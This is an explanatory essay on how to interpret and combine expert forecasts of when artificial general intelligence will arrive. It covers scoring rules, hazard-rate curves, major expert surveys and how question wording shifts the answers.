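# Estimating the probability of a transformative event within ten years from expert opinion

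## What does it mean to give a probability to an event that has never happened?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. It does not yet exist. Many researchers think its arrival would be a transformative event, one that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, and people who have to plan for it want to know how soon it might come. Forecasters usually answer with the probability that it will arrive by a certain date. Suppose someone gives a 20% probability that AGI will arrive by the end of 2036, ten years from December 2026.

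An insurer can estimate the chance that a 60-year-old dies within ten years by counting how many earlier 60-year-olds did. Nobody can estimate the chance of AGI by 2036 this way, because only one decade has started with the AI of December 2026, and it has barely begun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* discusses this as the "problem of the single case". If probability were simply frequency, a coin tossed once would have a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. AGI by 2036 would also have a probability of 0 or 1, and nobody could tell which until it arrived or the decade ended.

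We can get a frequency for an event that has never happened by counting similar cases, but the event belongs to several classes of cases, and their frequencies can differ. The encyclopedia's example is a man's chance of living to 80. He is a male, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor, and the share of people who reach 80 differs from group to group. Similarly, AGI belongs among the technologies that researchers have openly pursued for decades, among general-purpose technologies like electricity, and among the things that AI researchers have promised before. We cannot determine which of these classes to use by counting cases.

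### Degrees of belief

Since the 20% can't be a frequency, forecasters generally treat it as a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a probability. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, an AGI forecast from the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, describes its figures as "reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances".

Philosophers have long used bets to give such a probability a measurable meaning. A person's credence in AGI by 2036 is 20% if they would be equally willing to buy or sell, for 20 pence, a ticket that pays £1 if AGI arrives by then and nothing otherwise. Taken literally, this definition works badly for very large events, because the event can change what the payout is worth. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended, when he could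 not have used the money. A ticket on AGI has a milder form of this problem, since money could be worth much more or much less to its holder in a world that AGI had transformed. The definition works better if it uses the price a person regards as fair, whether or not they would actually bet.

Credences also have to be consistent with each other. Someone who gives 20% to AGI by 2036 cannot sensibly give 15% to AGI by 2040. If each ticket paid £1 when its prediction came true, a bookmaker could sell that person the 2036 ticket for 20 pence, buy the 2040 ticket from them for 15, and profit whatever happened. But a credence of either 1% or 99% can pass this test if the person's other credences are consistent with it. Checking how well someone's credences match the world requires a record of forecasts and outcomes.

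### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% probability, about 20% of them happen.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,499 questions that AI systems wrote about events in late 2025. The answer was yes for 29% of them. Someone who had answered "29%" every time would have had excellent calibration, but their forecasts wouldn't have shown which events were more likely.

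A scoring rule, a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known, also accounts for how well the forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't. The two common rules use the stated probability, *p*, and the outcome, *y*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

- Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²
- Logarithmic score = −ln *p* if the event happens, and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not

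Lower is better on both, though some forecasting sites flip the sign. Brier's original version ran from 0 to 2, as *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes, and the version now in common use halves the score. On the late-2025 questions, the person who always said 29% would have averaged a Brier score of about 0.21. The best AI model that Bosse and colleagues tested, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.134.

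Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a rule that dishonest forecasters could not game. It is easy to write a rule that is not proper. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting site, gives the example of a rule that awards forecasters the probability they gave to whatever happened, with higher scores being better. Asked whether a fair die will land on six, a forecaster who honestly says 17% scores 0.72 on average, while one who says 5% scores 0.80. Under the Brier rule, where lower scores are better, such exaggeration makes the expected score worse. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* and states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which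 is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

The two rules penalize confident mistakes differently. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the logarithmic score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it does not. The choice of rule therefore matters, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

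### How little one outcome settles

Suppose Ana gives AGI by the end of 2036 a probability of 20% and Ben gives it 10%. Their scores would be as follows.

| | AGI arrives by the end of 2036 | AGI does not arrive by then |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (20%), Brier | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Ben (10%), Brier | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Ana (20%), logarithmic | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| Ben (10%), logarithmic | 2.30 | 0.11 |

If AGI arrives, Ana scores better on both rules, but that does not prove Ben wrong, because he gave it a 10% chance. Ana gave it 20%, so its arrival favours her figure over his by two to one. Someone who had thought the two figures equally credible should now put two thirds of their confidence in Ana's. If AGI does not arrive, the outcome favours Ben's figure by 90 to 80, or nine to eight, which is close to no evidence.

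Judging forecasters on a single outcome can also reward recklessness. Someone who said 99% without good evidence would outscore both Ana and Ben if AGI arrived. On the Metaculus scale, where higher is better, a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely and says so has an expected score of 28. Saying 99% instead would earn 99 points if the event happened, but would lower the expected score to −34.

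Stronger evidence requires many questions. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that, if the events are independent, adding up a forecaster's logarithmic scores amounts to multiplying the probabilities they gave to the outcomes that occurred. Weak evidence from each question therefore compounds. If Ana and Ben disagreed in the same way, 20% against 10%, on 100 independent questions, and 20 of the events happened, the record would favour Ana by about 85 to one.

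That case is unusually easy because the outcomes matched Ana's number exactly. Real records are noisier. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation from a Metaculus employee, compared a perfect forecaster, who always knew the true probability, with forecasters whose numbers contained random error. One of them was off by 6.5 percentage points on average and still beat the perfect forecaster in about 24% of simulated tournaments with 50 questions. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large gap in skill, a standard significance test detected the difference less than half the time. Real questions are also often correlated, which makes skill even harder to detect. *the forecasting proficiency test*, by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, the large tournament that identified the first superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy), likewise estimates that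 it takes around 100 questions to tell skill from luck.

Nobody can observe 100 independent decades and count how often AGI arrives, so Ana's calibration has to be measured on other questions, such as elections, prices or next year's AI test scores. Applying it to AGI assumes that it carries over. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, warn that a forecaster may be well calibrated on short, precisely worded questions and poorly calibrated on long, vague ones. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of AGI forecasts by a careers charity, raises the same concern about forecasters chosen for their skill at predicting near-term news. Past forecasts about AI are more relevant, but they also concern milestones short of AGI.

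Ana's record on other questions seems to be a better guide to her AGI forecast when it is bad than when it is good. If half of the events to which she gives 20% happen, that is a good reason to distrust her 20% for AGI. If a fifth of them happen, that gives her AGI forecast some support, but only from questions that are easier to forecast.

### From one number to a curve

A forecast of "20% by 2036" is one point on a cumulative distribution, a curve that shows the probability that the event will have happened by each year. The curve never falls, and it may never reach 100% because the event might not happen at all. The median year is when the curve crosses 50%.

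Surveys rarely collect the whole curve. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among authors at leading AI conferences, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability for each milestone. Adamczewski (2024) describes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* how analysts then fit a continuous curve to each person's three points and merge the curves into one. Both steps involve judgement, so a published median year depends partly on the analysts' choices.

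Forecasters can also express the same information as a hazard rate, the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. With a constant hazard *h*, the probability that the event happens within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. A 50% probability within ten years requires *h* to be 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or about 6.7% a year. Dividing 50% by ten gives 5%, which is too low because each year's hazard applies only if the event has not already happened. A constant hazard of 5% a year gives a probability of only about 40% over ten years.

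| Probability of AGI by the end of 2036 | Constant hazard per year | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 2092 |
| 20% | 2.2% | 2058 |
| 50% | 6.7% | 2036 |
| 80% | 14.9% | 2031 |

The median years in this table depend heavily on the assumption of a constant hazard. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has used the same mathematics to describe how AI agents fail as tasks get longer, calls this the simplest model. The usual next step is the Weibull distribution, which adds a parameter, *k*, that lets the hazard rise or fall with time. Ord began with constant hazard as the default for AI agents, but gave it up when a new analysis of the data pointed to a falling hazard. There are no such data for AGI, so the shape of the curve is also a matter of opinion.

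A probability given to an event that has never happened is an opinion with large effects. Here are three Weibull curves that start at the end of 2026 and share a median at the end of 2046.

| Hazard over time | What a forecaster with this curve might believe | Probability by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Falling (*k* = 0.7) | Current methods get there soon, or the wait is long | 35% |
| Constant (*k* = 1) | One year is as likely as the next | 29% |
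| Rising (*k* = 3) | Several known obstacles have to fall first | 8% |

All three forecasters would say "2046" if a journalist asked them when to expect AGI. That answer is nearly useless for estimating the probability of AGI within ten years without the rest of each forecaster's probability curve.

Uncertainty alone can make the hazard fall over time, even for a technology that improves every year. A forecaster might give even odds to two views, one that the hazard is 15% a year because current methods are enough, and the other that it is 1% a year because they are not. The overall hazard in the first year is then 8%. If ten years pass without AGI, the 15% view becomes much less likely, and the overall hazard falls to about 3.5%.

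Old forecasts need to be corrected for the time that has passed before they are compared with new ones. Suppose a forecaster in 2023 gave a 5% probability to AGI by the end of 2026 and 43% to AGI by the end of 2036. AGI did not arrive by the end of 2026, so the corrected probability for 2036 is (43 − 5) / (100 − 5), or 40%. This correction accounts only for the dates that have passed, and the forecaster would need to update further on anything else learned since 2023.

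### Why this kind of question is hard

AGI has no precedent, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. People also disagree about what would count as AGI, so two forecasters who seem to contradict each other may have different events in mind.

Feedback on ten-year forecasts is slow and initially one-sided. A question about AGI by the end of 2036 can resolve yes on any day before then, but it can resolve no only when the period ends. Anyone who checks the settled questions in 2031 will therefore find only those that resolved yes. A forecaster who waits for each result before trying again will complete perhaps four such questions in a career. Sarma and colleagues compare the field to early climate projection and pandemic planning, where the stakes are high and the events are too rare for regular feedback.

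High stakes make forecasts about AGI harder to trust. A prediction that AGI is close can attract money and talent, which may bring it closer, and some of the experts best placed to judge are employed by the companies that would benefit. The stakes also rule out waiting for better evidence, since governments and companies will act on some estimate of the date whether or not they write it down.

Forecasters can draw on expert opinion, base rates (how often comparable events have happened), and trends in computing power, investment and the abilities of AI systems. These three sources overlap, because experts have usually seen the trends and know some of the history. Anyone who treats the sources as independent will therefore count some of the evidence twice.

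## What do experts now say about when AGI will arrive?

Expert forecasts of the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 range from roughly 15% to roughly 70%. A large panel of computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry gave the low figure, and people who work on preventing catastrophes gave the high one. All the group forecasts predate the autumn of 2026, when AI solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, so even the newest may be out of date.

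### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the broadest regular survey of expert opinion on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts, launched it in June 2025 and plans to ask the panel new questions every month for three years. At launch, the experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. More than half of the computer scientists were professors, and 20 of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The Institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public. It can check the answers to many of the questions later, so it should eventually learn which panelists are accurate.

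The eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question about AGI. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, where AGI means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
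- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote to the same article words the question differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That wording requires greater skill and sets no limit on cost. The Institute reports its figures under the two-part definition.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the median forecasts were a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

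2050 is the experts' even-odds date only if we leave out the 20% chance that most panelists never agree, or agree only after 2100. Multiplying each probability by 80% accounts for that chance.

| By | If most panelists agree before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Because 62.5% is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, the year when the overall probability reaches 50% moves to about 2057.

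We have to extrapolate backwards to get a figure for the end of 2036. The three conditional figures lie almost exactly on a Weibull curve with *k* between 1.4 and 1.5, which means the hazard rises gently. That curve gives a conditional probability of about 19% by the end of 2036, or 15% overall. A straight line from zero in spring 2026 to 20% at the end of 2039 gives almost the same overall figure.

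Multiplying medians is an approximation, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. For example, three experts might give 50%, 80% and 95% to agreement before 2100 and, if it happens, 10%, 25% and 60% that it happens by 2039. If the experts rank in the same order on both questions, the median overall probability is exactly 80% × 25%, or 20%. If they rank in different orders, it can be as low as 12.5% or as high as 24%.

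A bigger problem is that panelists are forecasting the panel's future opinion. Most of them may not agree that AGI exists until years after it arrives, so their dates may be later than the ones they would give for AGI itself. Such forecasts are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the article that launched the panel, treated a forecast of what panelists would say as a forecast of what would happen, and the Institute corrected it after readers noticed the mistake.

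Superforecasters on the panel gave nearly the same answers as the experts. They put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 80%, with a median year of 2047 if it happens, which implies a 40% chance by 2047. In 2022, before ChatGPT, the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by about the same date, though under a different definition.

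### AGI and transformation are separate forecasts

LEAP panelists also forecast the size of AI's impact by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale. Experts in the eighth wave gave an average probability of 24% to level 9, for which the Forecasting Research Institute uses agriculture as an example and, elsewhere, the Industrial Revolution. They gave another 11% to level 10, which is comparable to the rise of humans. The two add up to a 35% chance of a transformative event by 2040, compared with about 20% for AGI by 2039.

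The comparison is rough because the 35% is an average, which a few very high answers can pull up. Still, it suggests that some experts expect AI to transform society without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI, or before their colleagues agree that it has met it.

However, in the panel's tenth wave, in June and July 2026, panelists had to imagine that AI would progress rapidly and match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert still expected advanced economies to grow by only 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year recently. So we can't simply treat a forecast of AGI as a forecast of transformation. Neither the published highlights of that wave nor those of the ninth, in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks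 from AI*, contain a new date for AGI.

### AI researchers in general

ESPAI draws on a much larger pool by surveying researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In the 2023 wave, 2,778 researchers estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave it a 25% chance by the early 2030s and a 50% chance by 2047.

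AI Impacts ran another wave of its survey in December 2024, with more than 1,000 respondents, and published the results in September 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in the same month that the survey came out.

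AI researchers understand the technology, and a survey of thousands of them is less likely than a small gathering to attract only people with strong views about AGI. But 80,000 Hours points out that a researcher can publish for years on one kind of algorithm without learning to forecast the field as a whole.

### Metaculus and Samotsvety

Forecasters on Metaculus have made nearly 2,000 predictions on a question about AGI. In February 2026, they gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2020, their median forecast was 50 years away. In the year to February 2026, however, both dates moved later by two years.

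The Metaculus question has four conditions, one of which concerns robotics, so an AI that could do most office jobs might fail because it could not control a robot well enough. 80,000 Hours also thinks the definition is too lenient in other ways, because an AI could meet all four conditions without being able to manage a long project or produce a new scientific idea.

In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters with an exceptional record, estimated about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030, using the Metaculus definition. A year earlier, the XPT superforecasters had used the same definition and expected AGI much later. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, which probably explains some of the difference. But Samotsvety's members had also chosen to follow AI more closely than most generalists, which could mean they knew more or that they already believed AGI was near.

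### AI safety leaders

In February 2026, the organizers of a summit on existential risk surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers publicly. For this survey, AGI meant AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers had adopted it. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. Among the 48 who also gave a date for a 25% chance, the median was 2030.

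This definition includes physical jobs, and several respondents wrote that including them made their dates later. One would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer work alone.

Many of these people have spent years thinking about the question. They are also unlikely to include anyone who thinks AGI is a century away, since that person would have little reason to build a career on its dangers. One critic objected that the survey's organizers had invited people largely from a single intellectual circle and then given them each other's memos to read.

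### AI companies

Leaders of AI companies have given the earliest dates. The Forecasting Research Institute collected statements from December 2024 to August 2025:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.
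- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said five to ten years, possibly towards the lower end, which means between 2030 and 2035.
- Elon Musk of xAI put the chance that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%.

Only Musk gave a probability, and none of the four gave a definition precise enough to settle a bet. All four see new models before anyone else, but they also need to attract investors and staff. Todd still thinks company leaders have been only slightly too optimistic about the last 18 months.

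For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked 1,334 Anthropic staff and 10,980 US adults similar questions in August 2026. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff thought AI could do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

Neither question is about AGI, and work at an AI company may be unusually easy to automate. Staff also reported larger gains from AI today. At Anthropic, 59% said AI cuts some tasks to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Staff forecasts may partly reflect what they see every day, as well as any loyalty to their employer.

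### Individual views in November 2026

Some of the most recent forecasts come from individuals. On 13 November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how fast it advanced in mathematics. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Less than a week after Patel's article, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

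The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert. His median date for full automation was 2040.

If we treat Erdil's two answers as points on the same curve, the hazard is about 10% a year until the end of 2028 and about 4% a year after that. Erdil's probability of AGI by 2036 would then be around 45%, higher than a median of 2040 might suggest if the risk built up slowly.

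These people had seen the autumn's results, which makes their views valuable, but journalists and podcasters are more likely to notice people who change their minds. Patel also interviews AI researchers for a living, so his opinion partly reflects theirs.

### How far apart the forecasts are

The last column of this table is estimated from the published dates using a Weibull curve, with a correction for the time that has already passed without AGI. The figures are rounded to the nearest 5%.

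| Forecasters | Date and number | What AI must be able to do | Dates given | By the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April to May 2026, panel of 339 at launch | Non-physical work, with most panelists agreeing | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 | 15% |
| AI researchers (ESPAI) | Autumn 2023, 2,778 people | Every task, more cheaply than people | 25% by about 2032, 50% by 2047 | 25% |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026, one person | Beat any expert (first date), all work (second) | 20% before 2029, 50% by 2040 | 45% |
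| Metaculus | February 2026, nearly 2,000 forecasts | Four tests, including robotics | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | 65% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026, 59 people | Over 90% of jobs, more cheaply than people | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2033 | 70% |

Different definitions do not seem to explain the gap between LEAP's experts and the safety leaders. The safety leaders had to consider physical jobs and a lower cost, which should make their dates later, yet their even-odds year is 24 years earlier. LEAP's definition is stricter in covering every non-physical occupation, and waiting for a majority of the panel to agree could add some years, but probably not 24.

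Profession does not seem to explain the disagreement either. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in LEAP's first three waves, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. People in the AI industry were not noticeably more optimistic than economists.

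The groups differ more clearly in how their members were selected. The Institute recruited LEAP's experts largely for their standing in their fields. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and people who attend a summit on existential risk have usually decided already that AI is urgent. This selection could explain much of the gap, but it does not show which group is right. People who believe that AGI is near have a reason to study it closely, and in doing so they may have learned something that the others have missed.

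Members of each group also disagree widely with one another. In LEAP's first waves, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. The panel's launch paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), attributes about half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

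Published ranges often describe either how unsure each expert is or how much experts disagree, but not both. LEAP's range of 2039 to 2065 shows how unsure a typical expert is. The safety leaders' range of 2031 to 2036 covers the middle half of their individual even-odds dates, so it shows how closely they agree. One of them could give 2033 as an even-odds date and still think there was a substantial chance that AGI won't arrive before 2060. The narrower range therefore doesn't show that the safety leaders are more certain.

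### What the surveys could not take into account

One LEAP forecast was nearly reached before the survey's eighth wave closed. Panelists predicted the longest time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of 2026. A model's time horizon here is the length of software task that it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, with three days of the survey left, the evaluator METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

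These forecasts all predate the mathematical results. The ESPAI respondents answered in 2023 and 2024, the Metaculus figures and the safety leaders' survey date from February 2026, and the Anthropic staff answered in August, a month before the results. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution 14 years before that deadline.

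Patel's reaction suggests that experts surveyed again would give earlier dates, but the groups might not shift by the same amount. Someone who already expected AGI by 2033 had less reason to be surprised by what happened in the autumn than someone who expected it in 2057. If the LEAP experts shifted more than the safety leaders, the gap between their estimates of 15% and 70% would narrow.

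## How much does the answer depend on how the question is worded?

In October 2023, AI Impacts asked some AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views about AI. Nearly all of the 69-year gap must therefore come from the difference between the questions.

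Some changes of wording change the event itself. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from 2012 and 2013, "high-level machine intelligence" meant a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. ESPAI uses the same name for machines that beat human workers at every task and cost less. The two surveys therefore collected forecasts of different events, so a difference between their results may not reflect a change in opinion. Framing effects, where the answers change although the event is the same or nearly the same, are harder to correct for because the definitions don't explain them.

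### Tasks or occupations

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,714 answers to the question about tasks (HLMI) and 774 to the question about occupations (FAOL). Both groups read the same instructions to consider whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether anyone used them for it, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

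If the definitions justify any gap, HLMI should arrive later than FAOL. An occupation seems to consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and HLMI cannot arrive before FAOL. It could arrive later if some tasks belong to no occupation. The parts of an occupation that might seem to go beyond its tasks don't appear to change this. A surgeon has to decide what to do next, but that is also a task. A surgeon also has to take responsibility for the result, but if only a human can do that, it looks like the kind of advantage that respondents were supposed to ignore.

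The gap is not a fluke of one survey, because it also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 waves.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These dates come from curves that analysts fitted to the answers, but the gap is just as clear in the answers themselves. AI Impacts made a second random split, asking half the respondents for the probability of each milestone within a fixed number of years. Adamczewski has published a summary of their answers.

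| Time from October 2023 | HLMI, mean | HLMI, median | FAOL, mean | FAOL, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18.3% | 10% | 6.0% | 0% |
| 20 years | 34.7% | 30% | 12.3% | 2% |
| 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 54.6% | 50% | 24.7% | 10% |

At least half of the researchers who answered the ten-year question about occupations gave full automation a 0% chance. The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave much larger probabilities, so the result depends on the choice of average as well as the choice of question. The last row mixes 40 and 50 years because of a mistake in an early version of the survey. AI Impacts kept the mistake so that the waves would stay comparable.

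Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences besides the definitions. One is that only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Researchers who expected a war or a collapse in funding could therefore give later dates for FAOL, but they would have to be extremely pessimistic for this to explain the ten-year answers. Even if a disruption ruled out full automation, the mean probability would fall from 18.3% to 6.0% only if researchers put the chance of avoiding one for ten years at about a third.

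The other difference is that the FAOL question followed questions about particular occupations. Respondents first gave dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation that they expected to be among the last automated, and gave a date for that too. The most common choices were in computing and mathematics, which includes their own field. Full automation cannot come before the last occupation is automated, so respondents who had just given a late date for a hard job had little choice but to give a date at least as late for all jobs. The HLMI group was not asked about these occupations first and may not have thought of the hardest cases.

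Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, suggest that respondents may misread the questions in two ways. Respondents may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. They may also take "full automation of labor" to mean that employers have actually replaced everyone, even though they were told to consider only what is possible.

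If these explanations are right, the two groups were not answering quite the same question, even though the definitions nearly match.

A third estimate from the same survey is closer to the earlier date, 2047. Researchers judged how far their own area of AI had moved towards human-level performance since they joined it. Extending that pace gave a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This is weak support for 2047, because HLMI requires every area to reach human level, including the slowest.

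The ten-year estimate depends heavily on which of the two questions is used. The earlier estimate of 25% by the end of 2036 used AI researchers' HLMI answers. The same method applied to their FAOL answers gives about 7%. The FAOL result is also reported less often. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported either result. Six gave only HLMI, and one gave both.

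Adamczewski's remedy is to merge the two sets of answers with equal weight, which gives a 20% chance by 2048 and a 50% chance by 2073. A single figure makes it harder for people to pick the date they like. But neither group gave a date near 2073, and if one group misread its question, its answers still get half the weight. Adamczewski accepts that a purist might call expert opinion on this "undefined or unstable", but points out that the survey already merges answers to differently worded questions when it combines the two formats.

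### Asking for a probability or for a year

Those two formats come from the second random split. In the fixed-years format, respondents gave the probability that a milestone would be reached within 10, 20, and either 40 or 50 years. In the fixed-probabilities format, they gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. In both formats, the answers are three points on the same cumulative distribution, so a person with settled beliefs should give answers that fit the same curve either way.

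Respondents gave later dates in the fixed-years format. These are the median answers for HLMI.

| Chance of HLMI | Years away, fixed-probabilities format | Years away, fixed-years format |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 10 |
| 50% | 20 | 40 |

The wait is twice as long in the fixed-years format at both points. Grace and colleagues found the same ratio after fitting curves and combining them, with a 50% chance after 34 years in the fixed-years format and 17 in the other. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

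A Weibull curve through the two median dates from the fixed-probabilities question gives about a 24% chance of HLMI within ten years. Researchers who were asked for the ten-year probability directly gave a median of 10%. Asking for dates and calculating the probability from them can therefore more than double the estimate.

Nobody has shown why this happens, but respondents probably treat the numbers in the question as hints. A list of 10, 20 and 40 years suggests that 40 years is a reasonable time to wait. Asking for the year when the chance reaches 10% assumes that it will, so a respondent who would have written "0% within ten years" has to name a date.

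Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", which the analysts recorded as 100 million years. The mean wait for a 10% chance of FAOL was about 508,000 years, while the median was 40 years. Two such answers among the roughly 390 people who gave dates for FAOL would be enough to produce that mean.

Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. A forecaster with no better information can do the same, but should treat the gap between the two formats' average answers as part of the uncertainty. A larger sample does not reduce this part of the uncertainty, because even thousands of responses that pin down each average very precisely may not show which format is more accurate.

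Changes over time may be more trustworthy than the dates themselves if the wording stays the same. Between the 2022 and 2023 waves, the expected wait for a 50% chance fell from 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 years to 93 for FAOL. Both waits fell by about 35%, which suggests respondents to both questions were reacting to the same news. But between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 28 years later, although only about 100 people answered the FAOL question in 2016.

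### Very small probabilities

The largest framing effect in this field comes from an experiment, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023, in which college graduates estimated how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others saw the odds of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Answers about extinction risk from AI also differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between the two versions, according to Grace and colleagues.

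This is probably in large part because percentages leave little room at the bottom of the scale. Many people answer in whole numbers, so their smallest answer above zero is 1%. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely but possible may write 1% or 5% without comparing it with anything. On a percentage scale, 5% and 1 in 15 million are only about five points apart, whereas in the "1 in X" format people have to decide whether to add each extra zero.

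The examples may have mattered as much as the format. They help people who have no feel for small numbers by showing what a rare event's odds look like, but they could also suggest that the right answer is near the odds of a lightning strike. Since the second group got both the new format and the examples, the comparison can't separate their effects. It also doesn't show that the lower number is closer to the truth.

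The 2023 ESPAI asked AI researchers three differently worded questions about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answers were 5%, 10% and 5%. All three questions asked for a percentage, so the similar medians are little evidence of how researchers would answer in odds.

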